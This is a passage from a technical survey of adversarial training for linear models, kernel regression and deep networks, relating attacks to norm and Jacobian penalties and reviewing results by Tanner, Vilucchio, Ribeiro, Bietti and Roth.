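Sabelli compares two ideal schedules that avoid this problem. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the minimum as fast as possible, and exact line search reduces the adversarial loss as fast as possible. They differ most when the features have very unequal variances and the effective ridge parameter is small. At large radii the penalty dominates the variances, so unequal variances no longer make the schedules differ. Neither schedule is usable as it stands, because both require the true weights and the covariance.

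### Attack geometry and covariance

The low-variance feature lost most of its weight because the attack was round and the data were not. Suppose instead that the attacker's allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, so that the worst-case drop in a linear score is ε√(wᵀSw) for some positive definite matrix S. The derivation above then gives

w = (Σ + λS)⁻¹Σw\*.

If S = Σ, the attack's reach in each direction is proportional to the spread of the data, and all weights shrink by the same factor. With the example's numbers, the weights are about (0.96, 0.96).

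Suppose the label depends on x only through w\*·x. For Gaussian inputs and a convex, decreasing loss, the expected worst-case loss of a linear classifier then depends on its weights w only through w·Σw\*, w·Σw and w·Sw. Setting the gradient of this loss to zero shows that any non-zero minimiser is a multiple of (Σ + λS)⁻¹Σw\* for some λ ≥ 0, as in regression. If Σ and S are both multiples of the identity, any such minimiser is a multiple of w\* at every radius. Shrinking every weight by the same factor does not change a linear classifier's predictions, so with enough data adversarial training produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

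*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this that includes the rate. It lets n and d grow together with a fixed ratio α = n/d and assumes Gaussian inputs, labels from a noisy linear rule, and a convex, non-increasing loss with an added squared ℓ2 penalty. Test errors then converge to fixed values, which one can compute by solving eight equations instead of training a model. Simulations with d = 1,000 already agree well with these values. When all features are of the same type, adversarial and ordinary training differ in both ordinary and adversarial test error by at most a constant divided by α.

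This result changes when the features are of different types. Tanner and colleagues divided the features into blocks that can differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to the attack. With two equally useful blocks, one robust and one not, they varied the strength of the training perturbations on each block. Putting more of the training attack on the non-robust block raised the ordinary error and lowered the boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can flip. The adversarial error, which is the sum of the two, could rise or fall. A uniform defence did well because the same perturbation already affects features with small margins more. On the image data sets CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, both a uniform defence and one inversely proportional to the variance in each direction were effective.

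The loss in accuracy also depends on the attack's direction relative to w\*. When the attack was, on average, strongest in directions orthogonal to w\*, a large enough training radius eliminated the boundary error, because the model can ignore those directions without losing useful information. When the attack was concentrated along w\*, the adversarial error was lowest at a particular training radius, and finding that radius requires cross-validation.

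The weights (0.96, 0.18) from the two-feature example illustrate the trade-off. If the true label is the sign of w\*·x with w\* = (1, 1), these weights make about 2.6% errors without an attack, whereas the true weights make none. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1, their error is about 8.4%, compared with 11.2% for the true weights.

### Why tuning the ridge penalty does not replace the attack

Tanner and colleagues found that, at finite α, the ordinary test error still depended on the training radius even when they chose the ridge strength that minimised that error at each radius. They used round data, a round attack and a round penalty. In this setting, a well-chosen ridge penalty did not fully replace adversarial training, although the population result suggests that it could.

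Their equations suggest why. In a direction where the inputs have variance v and the training attack has squared extent a, the alignment of the trained weights with the true ones has the denominator

λ + Vv + Pa,

where λ is the strength of the explicit penalty and the equations determine the numbers V and P. With a round attack, a is the same everywhere, so Pa merely adds to λ, and a smaller explicit penalty can compensate for it. But the radius also shifts every margin inside the loss, which changes how much each training example contributes to the fit. No choice of λ undoes that shift.

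For small radii, Tanner and colleagues approximate adversarial training by the ordinary loss plus a multiple of √(wᵀSw) and a multiple of wᵀSw. The added terms are a norm and a squared norm, like the cross term and the ε² term in regression. Their coefficients depend on the fitted model and on the margins of the training points whose predictions change sign under attack. The approximation reproduced the learning curves qualitatively but was less stable numerically.

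### Choosing a penalty for a given attack

The adversarial training loss already contains the dual norm of the weights, but practitioners often add an explicit penalty, which also keeps the weights finite if the training set is separable even under attack. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) study which added penalty gives the lowest test error under attack. They extend the asymptotic analysis to ℓp attacks with penalties of the form λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|^r, where r is the order of the penalty. They assume Gaussian inputs with independent features of equal variance, and true weights drawn independently from one distribution.

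For ℓ∞ attacks, they compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, tuning the strength λ separately for each. With few examples per feature (small α), the ℓ1 penalty, which is dual to the attack, had the lowest error under attack. Only its boundary error went to zero as α did. Its advantage over the ℓ2 penalty was confined to large attack radii and small α. Without an attack, they expected the ℓ2 penalty to do best because the data are Gaussian.

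Between these extremes the best order changes smoothly, and at α = 1 it moved from 2 towards 1 as the radius grew. At intermediate radii, a penalty of order between 1 and 2 therefore beat both ℓ1 and ℓ2. At least for this kind of data, the dual norm is a good default against strong attacks but not weak ones. The preference for ℓ2 at small radii reflects the prior on the true weights, and sparse true weights would presumably favour ℓ1 at smaller radii.

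The same comparison gives a similar result for ellipsoidal attacks. If the perturbation δ must satisfy √(δᵀMδ) ≤ ε, the dual norm of w is √(wᵀM⁻¹w). Penalising the square of this norm gave the lowest error under attack, and the gap to the other penalties widened as ε grew. Vilucchio and colleagues allow correlated features in this case, but they assume that the input covariance, the attack matrix, the penalty matrix and the covariance of the true weights all have the same principal directions.

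Their second argument does not need Gaussian inputs. It bounds the gap between the worst-case error on the training set and on new data, for all weight vectors within a given penalty budget. The bound has one term that does not involve the attack and another proportional to

(ε/√n) × (the largest ‖w‖∗ that the budget allows).

A penalty that directly limits the dual norm keeps the second term small, which matters more as ε grows. Vilucchio and colleagues note that such bounds may be loose, so the bounds explain the direction of the effect and the Gaussian formulas give its size. They support the Gaussian assumption with results showing that high-dimensional linear models have the same test errors for many input distributions.

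A small dual norm is still an indirect target if one cares only about attacks that leave the true answer unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study perturbations that flip a linear classifier's prediction but satisfy w\*·δ = 0, so that the true score stays the same. They prove that such a perturbation exists at x exactly when

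ε × D ≥ |w·x|,

where D is the smallest value of ‖w − μw\*‖∗ over all numbers μ, which is the distance from w to the line through w\* in the dual norm. For Gaussian inputs the share of inputs with this property is

2Φ(εD/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The argument for a dual-norm penalty is that ‖w‖∗ is an upper bound on D, but the two-feature example shows that the bound can fall while D rises. For the true weights, ‖w‖ is 1.41 and D is zero, so no consistent attack exists. For the adversarially trained weights, ‖w‖ is 0.97 and D is 0.55, and an attacker with radius 0.1 can flip about 4.6% of predictions without changing the true score. Shrinking the weight on the low-variance feature made the classifier harder to attack overall but turned it away from w\*. With limited data, ordinary training would not find w\* exactly either, and adding a penalty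 may then reduce D as well as the norm.

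## Kernel regression with perturbations in feature space

Kernel regression fits curved functions, but it is still a linear model in a transformed version of the input. The worst-case loss has the same closed form as in linear regression if the adversary perturbs the transformed input, but generally has no closed form if the adversary perturbs the original input.

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−τ‖x − x′‖₂²), where τ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Every kernel is an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) of feature vectors, where φ maps inputs into a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. A fitted function has the form f(x) = f·φ(x), where f is a weight vector in feature space whose length ‖f‖ is the kernel norm. Kernel ridge regression minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖f‖². Its solution is a sum of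 the functions k(·, xᵢ) weighted by coefficients αᵢ, so the computation needs only the n × n matrix K of kernel values between training inputs.

When an attacker moves x to x + δ, the feature vector φ(x + δ) follows a curved path, and the prediction is not linear in δ. The training objective is still convex in f, but evaluating it requires a search over δ that can get stuck in local maxima. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, instead add a perturbation d of length at most ε to φ(x). The prediction then changes by f·d, which is at most ε‖f‖, so the worst-case squared loss is

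(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)².

This is the linear formula for ℓ2 perturbations, with f in place of w. The ℓ∞ formula also has a counterpart. In that case, f is a sum of functions fⱼ from different kernels, the attacker may perturb each kernel's features by up to ε, and the norm term is ε Σⱼ‖fⱼ‖. With one linear kernel per input coordinate, this is ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training.

### What is lost between feature space and input space

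The feature-space loss is an upper bound on the loss under certain input attacks. If φ(x + δ) lies within ε of φ(x), then the difference between the two is one of the allowed perturbations d, so the feature-space adversary can do at least as much damage as δ. For a linear kernel, the condition is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and the two problems are identical. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between the feature vectors is 2 − 2exp(−τ‖δ‖₂²), so the bound covers every δ with

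‖δ‖₂ ≤ √((1/τ) log(2/(2 − ε²))).

With τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this radius is about 0.071. Ribeiro and colleagues' table of these radii mistakenly has ε instead of ε², which would give 0.23. Their polynomial kernel result also needs correcting. They prove that a small distance in feature space implies a small input perturbation, but the bound requires the converse. For degree two or higher, their stated region is too large at small radii.

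The bound can be very loose. Take τ = 1 and f(x) = exp(−x²), whose kernel norm is 1. A feature perturbation of size 0.1 can change the prediction by 0.1 at every x. An input perturbation of size 0.071 can change it by only 0.005 at the peak, by 0.06 where the curve is steepest, and by almost nothing far from the peak. The worst feature perturbation d points along f, and changing the input usually cannot move φ(x) in that direction. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1, but φ(x) + d usually does not.

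An input attack therefore penalises the variation of f near the training points, whereas a feature attack adds a penalty on the norm of f to the loss on every example. Training in feature space gives a guarantee against input attacks, but its solution generally differs from that of input-space training and may be smoother than necessary. The guarantee is also weak against ℓ∞ attacks if there are many features, as it is for minimum ℓ2-norm interpolators in linear regression.

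### Repeated ridge regression

The sum inside the square prevents a direct solution. Ribeiro and colleagues remove it with an identity known as the η-trick. For positive a and b,

(a + b)² = min of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over 0 < η < 1,

and the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). For each example, set a = |rᵢ|, where rᵢ is the residual, and b = ε‖f‖. For fixed values of η, the objective is a ridge problem in which example i has weight

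vᵢ = 1 + ε‖f‖/|rᵢ|

and the penalty strength is

λ = ε² + ε × (mean absolute residual)/‖f‖.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and λ = ε, solves the ridge problem, recomputes vᵢ and λ from the solution, and repeats. Each ridge problem has the closed-form solution α = (K + nλV⁻¹)⁻¹y, where V is the diagonal matrix of the weights. Both steps lower the same jointly convex function, so the iterations approach the global minimum. In practice, adding a tiny constant to a² and b² prevents division by zero when a residual is zero.

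With a single example, k(x, x) = 1 and y = 1, the prediction after step k is 1/(1 + εᵏ). At ε = 0.5 the first four predictions are 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, approaching an exact fit, while at ε = 2 they are 0.33, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.06, approaching zero. The limit jumps at ε = 1, as in the linear model.

The final λ has the same form as the matching ridge strength in linear regression, but here the match with ridge is usually only approximate. In kernel ridge regression, αᵢ = rᵢ/(nλ). In adversarial training,

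αᵢ = (rᵢ + ε‖f‖sᵢ)/(nλ),

where sᵢ is the sign of the residual. With a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, the functions k(·, xᵢ) are linearly independent, so two fits are equal only if all their coefficients are equal. That can happen at a positive ridge strength only if all the non-zero residuals have the same size. In other cases adversarial training gives relatively more influence to examples that it already fits well.

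### How fast the solvers are

The kernel solver grew out of work on linear models. In 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues described the optimisation for those models as "still quite inefficient". The regression solver in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* uses the η-trick, which under ℓ∞ attacks gives each weight wⱼ its own ridge penalty, proportional to 1/|wⱼ|. This drives small weights towards zero.

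On the wheat data with 55,067 genetic features, this solver converged in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. The speedup was smaller in a timing test on smaller problems. With 1,000 features, the solver took 1.1 seconds, compared with 8.1 for CVXPY's default solver and 5.8 for the commercial solver MOSEK. With 30,000 features, the times were 42, 165 and 100 seconds. The solver is faster partly because each ridge step takes on the order of n²p operations when there are more features p than examples n, so the computation per step grows only linearly with p.

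Plain gradient descent on the closed-form loss was much slower. After 10,000 iterations it was still about 10⁻⁶ above the minimum. A version of the ridge solver that solves each step approximately with the conjugate gradient method came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum in 100 iterations, each requiring a similar amount of computation.

For classification, the solver instead replaces the norm in the loss with a new variable t and requires t to be at least ε‖w‖∗. This makes the objective smooth and moves the norm's kink into the constraint. After each gradient step, the solver projects back onto the allowed set, which for ℓ∞ attacks takes little more than sorting the weights. The guaranteed error after k steps falls like 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original loss.

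*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) reuses the ridge solver for the adversarial regression problems in its method. In the kernel version, each step takes on the order of n³ operations because K is an n × n matrix. Ribeiro and colleagues expect conjugate gradients and low-rank approximations of K to reduce this number, but did not test them.

### Adapting to noise and smoothness

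As in linear regression, the penalty scales with the noise, so the radius ε need not depend on it. Let σ be the size of the noise and R the kernel norm of the true function. For a reasonable fit and a small ε, the ridge strength λ is roughly proportional to εσ/R. Let c be the largest average product of unit-size noise with any function of kernel norm 1, which measures how easily the model can fit noise. The bound of Ribeiro and colleagues for kernel ridge regression is smallest at λ = cσ/R. Choosing ε proportional to c therefore makes λ roughly follow this value, and requires no knowledge of σ or R.

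For Gaussian noise and any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, c is of order 1/√n. A radius proportional to 1/√n then gives an average squared error of order σR/√n on the training inputs. Kernel ridge regression reaches the same rate only if λ depends on σ/R. With λ set to c, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n, which is much larger when the noise is weak.

A second bound gives faster rates, such as σ²p/n for a linear kernel with p features, but only for a radius below a multiple of (σ/R) × p/n. Choosing such a radius again requires some knowledge of σ/R, and the default radius of order 1/√n is too large when n is large. The theory therefore does not show that one default radius gives the best rate for every target.

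Experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues support this. They fitted a smooth sine wave and a discontinuous square wave, using the Gaussian kernel and three Matérn kernels, a family whose parameter sets the smoothness of the fitted functions. Adversarial training with the default radius adapted to the sine wave, where its test error fell about as fast with n as that of cross-validated kernel ridge regression. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, the observed rates were n^(−1.06) for adversarial training and n^(−1.07) for ridge. The default adapted only partly to the square wave, where the same kernel gave n^(−0.45) for adversarial training and n^(−0.73) for ridge, so ten times as much data would reduce their errors by factors of about 2.8 and 5.4.

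### Performance on real data

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the methods on five regression data sets, whose targets are the age of abalone (a shellfish), diabetes progression, mortality in polluted cities, violent crime rates and the taste ratings of wine. They chose τ by cross-validation for both methods. They also chose λ this way for ridge, but used the default radius for adversarial training. The table shows R² on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. The attack changes each input feature by up to 0.1.

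| Data set | Feature-space training, no attack | Ridge, no attack | Feature-space training, attacked | Ridge, attacked | Input-space training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Pollution | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| US crime | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Wine | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.15 |

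Without an attack, feature-space training with the default radius matched tuned ridge regression on every data set. Under attack, feature-space training did better than ridge, most clearly on abalone, crime and wine. On abalone, a larger fixed radius of 0.1 raised the score under attack to 0.30 but lowered the score without an attack from 0.57 to 0.38.

The last column is surprising because these models were trained against the same kind of attack used in the test, yet they did hardly better than ridge. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. This is plausible, since input-space training used 300 epochs of a gradient method on a problem without an exact inner solution. The baseline may also have been weak, and its training radius is unclear because the text gives 0.05 and the tables give 0.1. The comparison shows that solving a surrogate problem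 exactly can work better than solving the target problem approximately, but not that feature perturbations are a better model of input attacks.

### Deep networks and a norm that nobody can compute

The same reasoning extends to deep networks if one can treat them as functions with a kernel norm. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, use a multi-layer kernel whose function space contains convolutional networks, provided that smooth approximations replace the ReLU units. For this kernel, feature vectors are never farther apart than their inputs, so

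|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖x − x′‖₂.

A small kernel norm therefore limits how much an ℓ2 perturbation of any input can change the output. For a loss whose slope is at most 1 in absolute value, such as the hinge or logistic loss, the worst-case loss at radius ε is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖. This is only an upper bound, for the same reason as with the Gaussian kernel.

This norm can't be computed for a real network, but it can be bounded from above and below. The norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of f·u over all feature vectors u of length at most 1. Restricting u to the differences φ(x + δ) − φ(x) with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1 gives a lower bound, which is the largest change in output that a perturbation of size at most 1 can cause. The largest gradient norm ‖∇f(x)‖₂ over all inputs is also a lower bound. The spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices give an upper bound. Adversarial penalties and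 gradient penalties therefore reduce lower bounds on the kernel norm, while spectral-norm penalties reduce an upper bound.

Bietti and colleagues turn the lower bounds into penalties separate from the loss, and approximate the largest value over all inputs by the largest in each training batch. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, perturbs only the training points, and its effect fades on examples that the model classifies confidently, as it does in linear classification.

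They tested the methods on small training sets, where controlling a norm should help most. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and data augmentation, an 11-layer VGG network (a standard convolutional design) reached 51.3% accuracy with either weight decay or ℓ2 adversarial training. It reached 54.8% with the squared gradient penalty on f and 54.1% with a limit on the layers' spectral norms. On 51 protein classification tasks with 100 sequences each, the best method combined the adversarial penalty with the spectral limit and scored 0.63 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.43 for weight decay and 0.49 for adversarial training. These results support controlling the norm from both sides, but they concern accuracy without an attack.

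With the full CIFAR-10 training set and attacks at test time, the order changed. Controlling spectral norms alone did not produce robust models, whereas adversarial training worked well, especially when combined with a spectral limit. As the training radius grew, adversarial training reduced the largest output change around the training examples but increased the product of the layers' spectral norms. The two quantities stayed closer together with the separate penalties. Bietti and colleagues infer that adversarially trained networks may have a large kernel norm and be stable only near the training data. This inference is tentative because the product of spectral norms can greatly overstate the kernel norm. It is still evidence against treating adversarial training of deep networks as a penalty on one global norm, and it favours a description in terms of the network's derivatives at the training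 points.

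## Deep networks and the operator norm of the Jacobian

Adversarial training seems to make a deep network stable near its training data without keeping any global norm small. Roth and colleagues describe this stability with the Jacobian and prove that one version of adversarial training equals ordinary training plus a penalty on an operator norm of the Jacobian at each training point. The proof covers only very small radii and an attacker who tries to move the logits, the output scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Their experiments use larger radii and an attacker who raises the usual cross-entropy loss, so they test a looser claim than the theorem.

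### A global bound and a local norm

Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices of a ReLU network with L layers. On the linear region around x, the Jacobian is

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The spectral norm σ(J(x)) is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small ℓ2 perturbation of x. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, and no D has a spectral norm above 1, so

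σ(J(x)) ≤ σ(W₁) × ⋯ × σ(W_L) for every x.

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato turned this bound into a penalty by adding (λ/2) Σ σ(W_l)² to the training loss. The penalty does not depend on the data, so each layer's norm estimate only needs updating once per training step. The bound holds for test inputs as well as training inputs.

However, this bound can be far too large. For example, a network can have two layers with diagonal weight matrices, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). Where both hidden units are on, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has spectral norm 1, but the bound is 100.

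Even the exact largest norm over all inputs can overstate how much small perturbations of the data change the output. Suppose a classifier outputs −1 for inputs below 0 and 1 for inputs above 0.01, with a straight line in between. Its slope is 200 between those points and 0 elsewhere. If all the data lie well away from this stretch, no small perturbation of a data point changes the output, yet a global penalty still heavily penalizes the slope of 200. Roth and colleagues therefore expect a global penalty to act mostly in parts of the input space that contain no data, and a local one to act near the data.

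The local penalty adds (λ/2)σ(J(x))² to the loss at each training input x. Estimating σ(J(x)) takes several forward and backward passes per example, so the penalty needs about as much compute as adversarial training. It also gives no guarantee at test inputs, where σ(J(x)) may be larger.

### The worst change in the logits

The (p,q) operator norm of a matrix J, written ‖J‖_{p,q}, is the largest ℓq norm of Jv over all v with ℓp norm 1. For p = q = 2 it is the spectral norm. The theorem concerns a form of adversarial training that minimises the average over training examples of

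ordinary loss at x + λ × max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q, the maximum running over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is the vector of logits. This objective keeps the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input, whereas the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues contains only the loss at the attacked input. The attacker here tries to move the logits as far as possible in any direction, whether or not this makes the prediction worse. Adversarial logit pairing, a training method that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, uses a loss of this general type.

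Suppose that the whole ball of radius ε around x lies in one linear region. Then f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ for every allowed δ. Each such δ is ε times a vector of ℓp norm at most 1, so the maximum is ε‖J(x)‖_{p,q} by the definition of the operator norm. The objective is therefore the average of

ordinary loss at x + λε‖J(x)‖_{p,q}.

The two objectives have the same value, an identity in the strict sense of Bertsimas and Copenhaver, but only for weights that meet the condition at every training point. The penalty depends on the training inputs through J(x) but not on how well the network fits their labels, so it does not shrink on examples the network classifies confidently.

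### From gradient steps to the power method

The identity assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum. The rest of the theorem shows that an attack searching for this maximum by projected gradient ascent takes the same steps as a standard algorithm for computing operator norms.

We first take p = q = 2. The iterative attack starts at a random point in the ball, because at x itself the change in the logits is zero and has no direction.

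1. Compute the change in the logits, f(x + δ) − f(x), and divide it by its length to get a unit vector u.
2. Pass u backwards through the network to get Jᵀu, the direction in which the change grows fastest.
3. Move δ a distance α in that direction and project back into the ball.

When α is very large, the previous δ hardly affects the result, and the projection gives δ = εv, where v is Jᵀu divided by its length. Inside one linear region, u is proportional to J times the previous v. The new v is therefore JᵀJ times the previous one, rescaled to length 1, which is the power method for the largest singular value. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates.

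For J = diag(3, 1), starting from v = (1, 1)/√2, the rounds are:

| Rounds | v | Length of Jv | Change in logits at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 2.24 | 0.224 |
| 1 | (0.994, 0.110) | 2.98 | 0.298 |
| 2 | (1.000, 0.012) | 3.00 | 0.300 |

In each round, the second component shrinks by a factor of nine relative to the first. If the singular values were 3 and 2.9, it would shrink by only about 7% per round. The slower convergence would matter little for the penalty, because the Jacobian would stretch every direction between the two by a factor of at least 2.9.

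Other norms change only how the algorithm rescales its vectors. With ℓ∞ perturbations, for example, v is the vector of signs of Jᵀu, as in the fast gradient sign method.

### Conditions of the theorem

Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues assumes that the perturbation ball lies inside one linear region, the attack loss is the ℓq norm of the change in the logits, the step size is infinite, and p and q are in {1, 2, ∞}. Some of these conditions are more restrictive than others.

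The infinite step size is a mild assumption. It makes the attack match the power method step by step, but an attack with smaller steps gives the same objective if it reaches the same maximum. When Roth and colleagues varied the step size in adversarial training, robustness rose with the step size at first, then levelled off and did not change significantly even at very large values.

The restriction on p also concerns the steps, while the identity between the two objectives holds for any p and q. An attack step first rescales the gradient to get the steepest direction for the ℓp norm, and the projection after an infinite step applies the same rescaling again. The second rescaling has no effect for p = 1, 2 or ∞, but it does for other values. For example, with p = 3 and a gradient of (4, 1), the power method rescales once and moves to a multiple of (2, 1), while the attack moves to a multiple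 of (1.41, 1).

More seriously, some of the norms are NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm computes them efficiently for every matrix. The table lists the operator norm in each case.

| Perturbation norm | Logit change in ℓ1 | Logit change in ℓ2 | Logit change in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest ℓ1 norm of a column | Largest ℓ2 norm of a column | Largest absolute entry |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard | Largest singular value | Largest ℓ2 norm of a row |
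| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | Largest ℓ1 norm of a row |

In the NP-hard cases the iteration can stop at the wrong answer. Let J have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with ℓ∞ perturbations and the ℓ2 norm of the logit change. The best direction is v = (1, 1), which gives a norm of √18 ≈ 4.24. But v = (1, −1) gives Jv = (1, −1), and multiplying by Jᵀ gives (1, −1) again, so the iteration stays there with an estimate of 1.41. About a tenth of uniformly random starting points lead to this lower estimate. The attack and the norm computation still agree in this case because they take the same steps, but neither finds the operator norm.

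The condition on the ball is also strict. Inside a linear region, the input zᵢ to each ReLU unit is a linear function of x, so the distance from x to the point where the unit switches is |zᵢ(x)|/‖∇zᵢ(x)‖∗. The theorem's largest allowed radius at x is the smallest of these distances over all units. A single unit with zᵢ = 0.01 and a gradient of norm 1 limits the radius to 0.01, and large networks have many units. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian is nearly constant across the ball. They leave a proof to future work, because the effect of crossing a boundary depends on the particular weights and on which units are on.

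### Moving the logits and raising the loss

The choice of attack loss matters even inside one linear region. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin m(x), the logit of the correct class minus that of the other class. Let h be the gradient of m with respect to x. Then the worst-case cross-entropy is

log(1 + exp(−(m(x) − ε‖h‖∗))).

This is the formula for a linear classifier with h in place of w. The norm is again inside the loss, so its effect fades on confident examples. It is the norm of a single vector, h, rather than the operator norm of J.

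The two norms can differ a lot. If J has rows (5, 0) and (5, 1), its spectral norm is about 7.1, but h is (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the label, and has length 1. Moving the input along the first coordinate changes both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A penalty on the spectral norm suppresses this harmless change, while cross-entropy training does not. With more classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Its entries sum to zero, so an attack gains nothing by moving all the logits equally. Roth and colleagues derive this gradient in an appendix, but their theorem does not cover cross-entropy.

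*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) compares the operator norm of J with the norm of Jᵀe for squared error, where e is the vector of errors at the unperturbed input. The networks are neural operators, which learn to solve families of differential equations. In the experiments, the damage from attacks of finite size followed the norm of Jᵀe more closely, especially at small radii.

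The same example matrix shows why. For J = diag(3, 1), e = (0, 1) and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0, 0.1), which raises the squared error from 1 to 1.21. Moving along the dominant singular direction raises it only to 1.09. If e is zero, the dominant direction is the worst one. The loss in Roth and colleagues' theorem measures the distance from the network's unperturbed output, which is zero before any perturbation, so the worst-case loss depends on J only through its operator norm.

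### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues tested the correspondence on CIFAR-10 with a 7-layer convolutional network and with WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. Adversarial training used ten steps of projected gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size of one fifth of the radius. The radii were 1.75 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, the smallest at which the ordinarily trained network misclassified almost every attacked input. They fine-tuned the penalised networks from a pre-trained one. The table shows how closely the tuning matched the methods on clean accuracy.

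| Training | 7-layer network, clean accuracy | WRN-28-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Local spectral norm penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.9% | – |
| Local (∞,2) operator norm penalty | 83.0% | – |
| Global spectral norm penalty | 81.5% | – |

The match is approximate, with a gap of one point for ℓ2 on the smaller network. The global penalty reduced clean accuracy by 12 points, more than any other method did, so its small gain in robustness cannot be due to a penalty too weak to have any effect. Updating its norm estimates ten times per training step instead of once made no significant difference.

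For both architectures, adversarial training and the norm penalty gave similar accuracy under attack, far above that of the standard network. The same was true on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, and for ℓ∞ training with the (∞,2) norm. That norm is NP-hard to compute, so the penalty uses the value the iteration finds, which may be below the true norm. Roth and colleagues plot the accuracies under attack without tabulating them, so small differences are hard to judge. They used ten attack steps by default but report that their conclusions held with more.

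They computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at 200 test images and at attacked copies of them. To do this, they fixed the on/off pattern of the network's units, passed randomly perturbed copies of each image through the network, and recovered the Jacobian by linear regression. Adversarial training and the local penalty both greatly reduced the singular values, but the global penalty left them almost the same as after standard training.

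This supports the claim that adversarial training shrinks the local norm, although the theorem is about the Jacobian of the logits. The last weight matrix can magnify some directions in the hidden layer and discard others, so similar singular values in the hidden layer do not guarantee similar ones at the output.

The adversarial perturbations also aligned strongly with the singular directions that have the largest singular values, and less with the others. The result holds for attacks on cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover. It is weaker support than it seems, however, because passing any vector u backwards through J gives

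Jᵀu = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·u)vᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the output and input directions of the i-th singular value. Large singular values dominate this sum unless u is nearly perpendicular to their output directions. For J = diag(3, 1) and u = (1, 1)/√2, a single backward pass already gives a direction with a cosine of 0.95 to the dominant one. Alignment alone therefore cannot tell the power method from an ordinary gradient step.

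Roth and colleagues use the alignment to explain why single-step adversarial training and input-gradient penalties protect poorly against iterative attacks, since one backward pass only roughly approximates the dominant direction. This explanation fits the attack loss in their theorem but is incomplete for cross-entropy. In a two-class problem, a single gradient step already finds the worst perturbation within a linear region, so further steps can help only if the perturbation leaves that region.

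### How linear the trained networks are

The theorem is relevant to training at a radius of 1.75 only if the Jacobian changes slowly within the ball. Adversarially trained networks were nearly linear out to the training radius, and so were networks trained with the local penalty. Roth and colleagues then followed the Jacobian's largest singular value along random and adversarial directions. It grew large a short distance from the data point in the standard network but stayed low in the adversarially trained and penalised networks.

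They also measured the share of ReLU units that stayed on or stayed off when they added noise to an input. Adversarial training and the local penalty both raised this share around test images, so the linear regions there became larger. Neither method had any effect around inputs drawn uniformly at random, which do not look like images. There is no reason to expect a global penalty to affect the two kinds of input differently, so this is good evidence that adversarial training acts mainly near the data.

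The approximation still weakens with distance. Larger perturbations aligned less with the dominant singular direction of the Jacobian at the original image. This happened with all training methods, though alignment was higher for the adversarially trained and locally penalised networks.

These measurements describe networks at the end of training. The standard network is much less linear, and the locally penalised networks started from a pre-trained network. Early in training, the attacked loss and the Jacobian penalty may therefore move the weights in different directions, even if both eventually lead to networks on which they nearly agree.

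### Which penalty the experiments used

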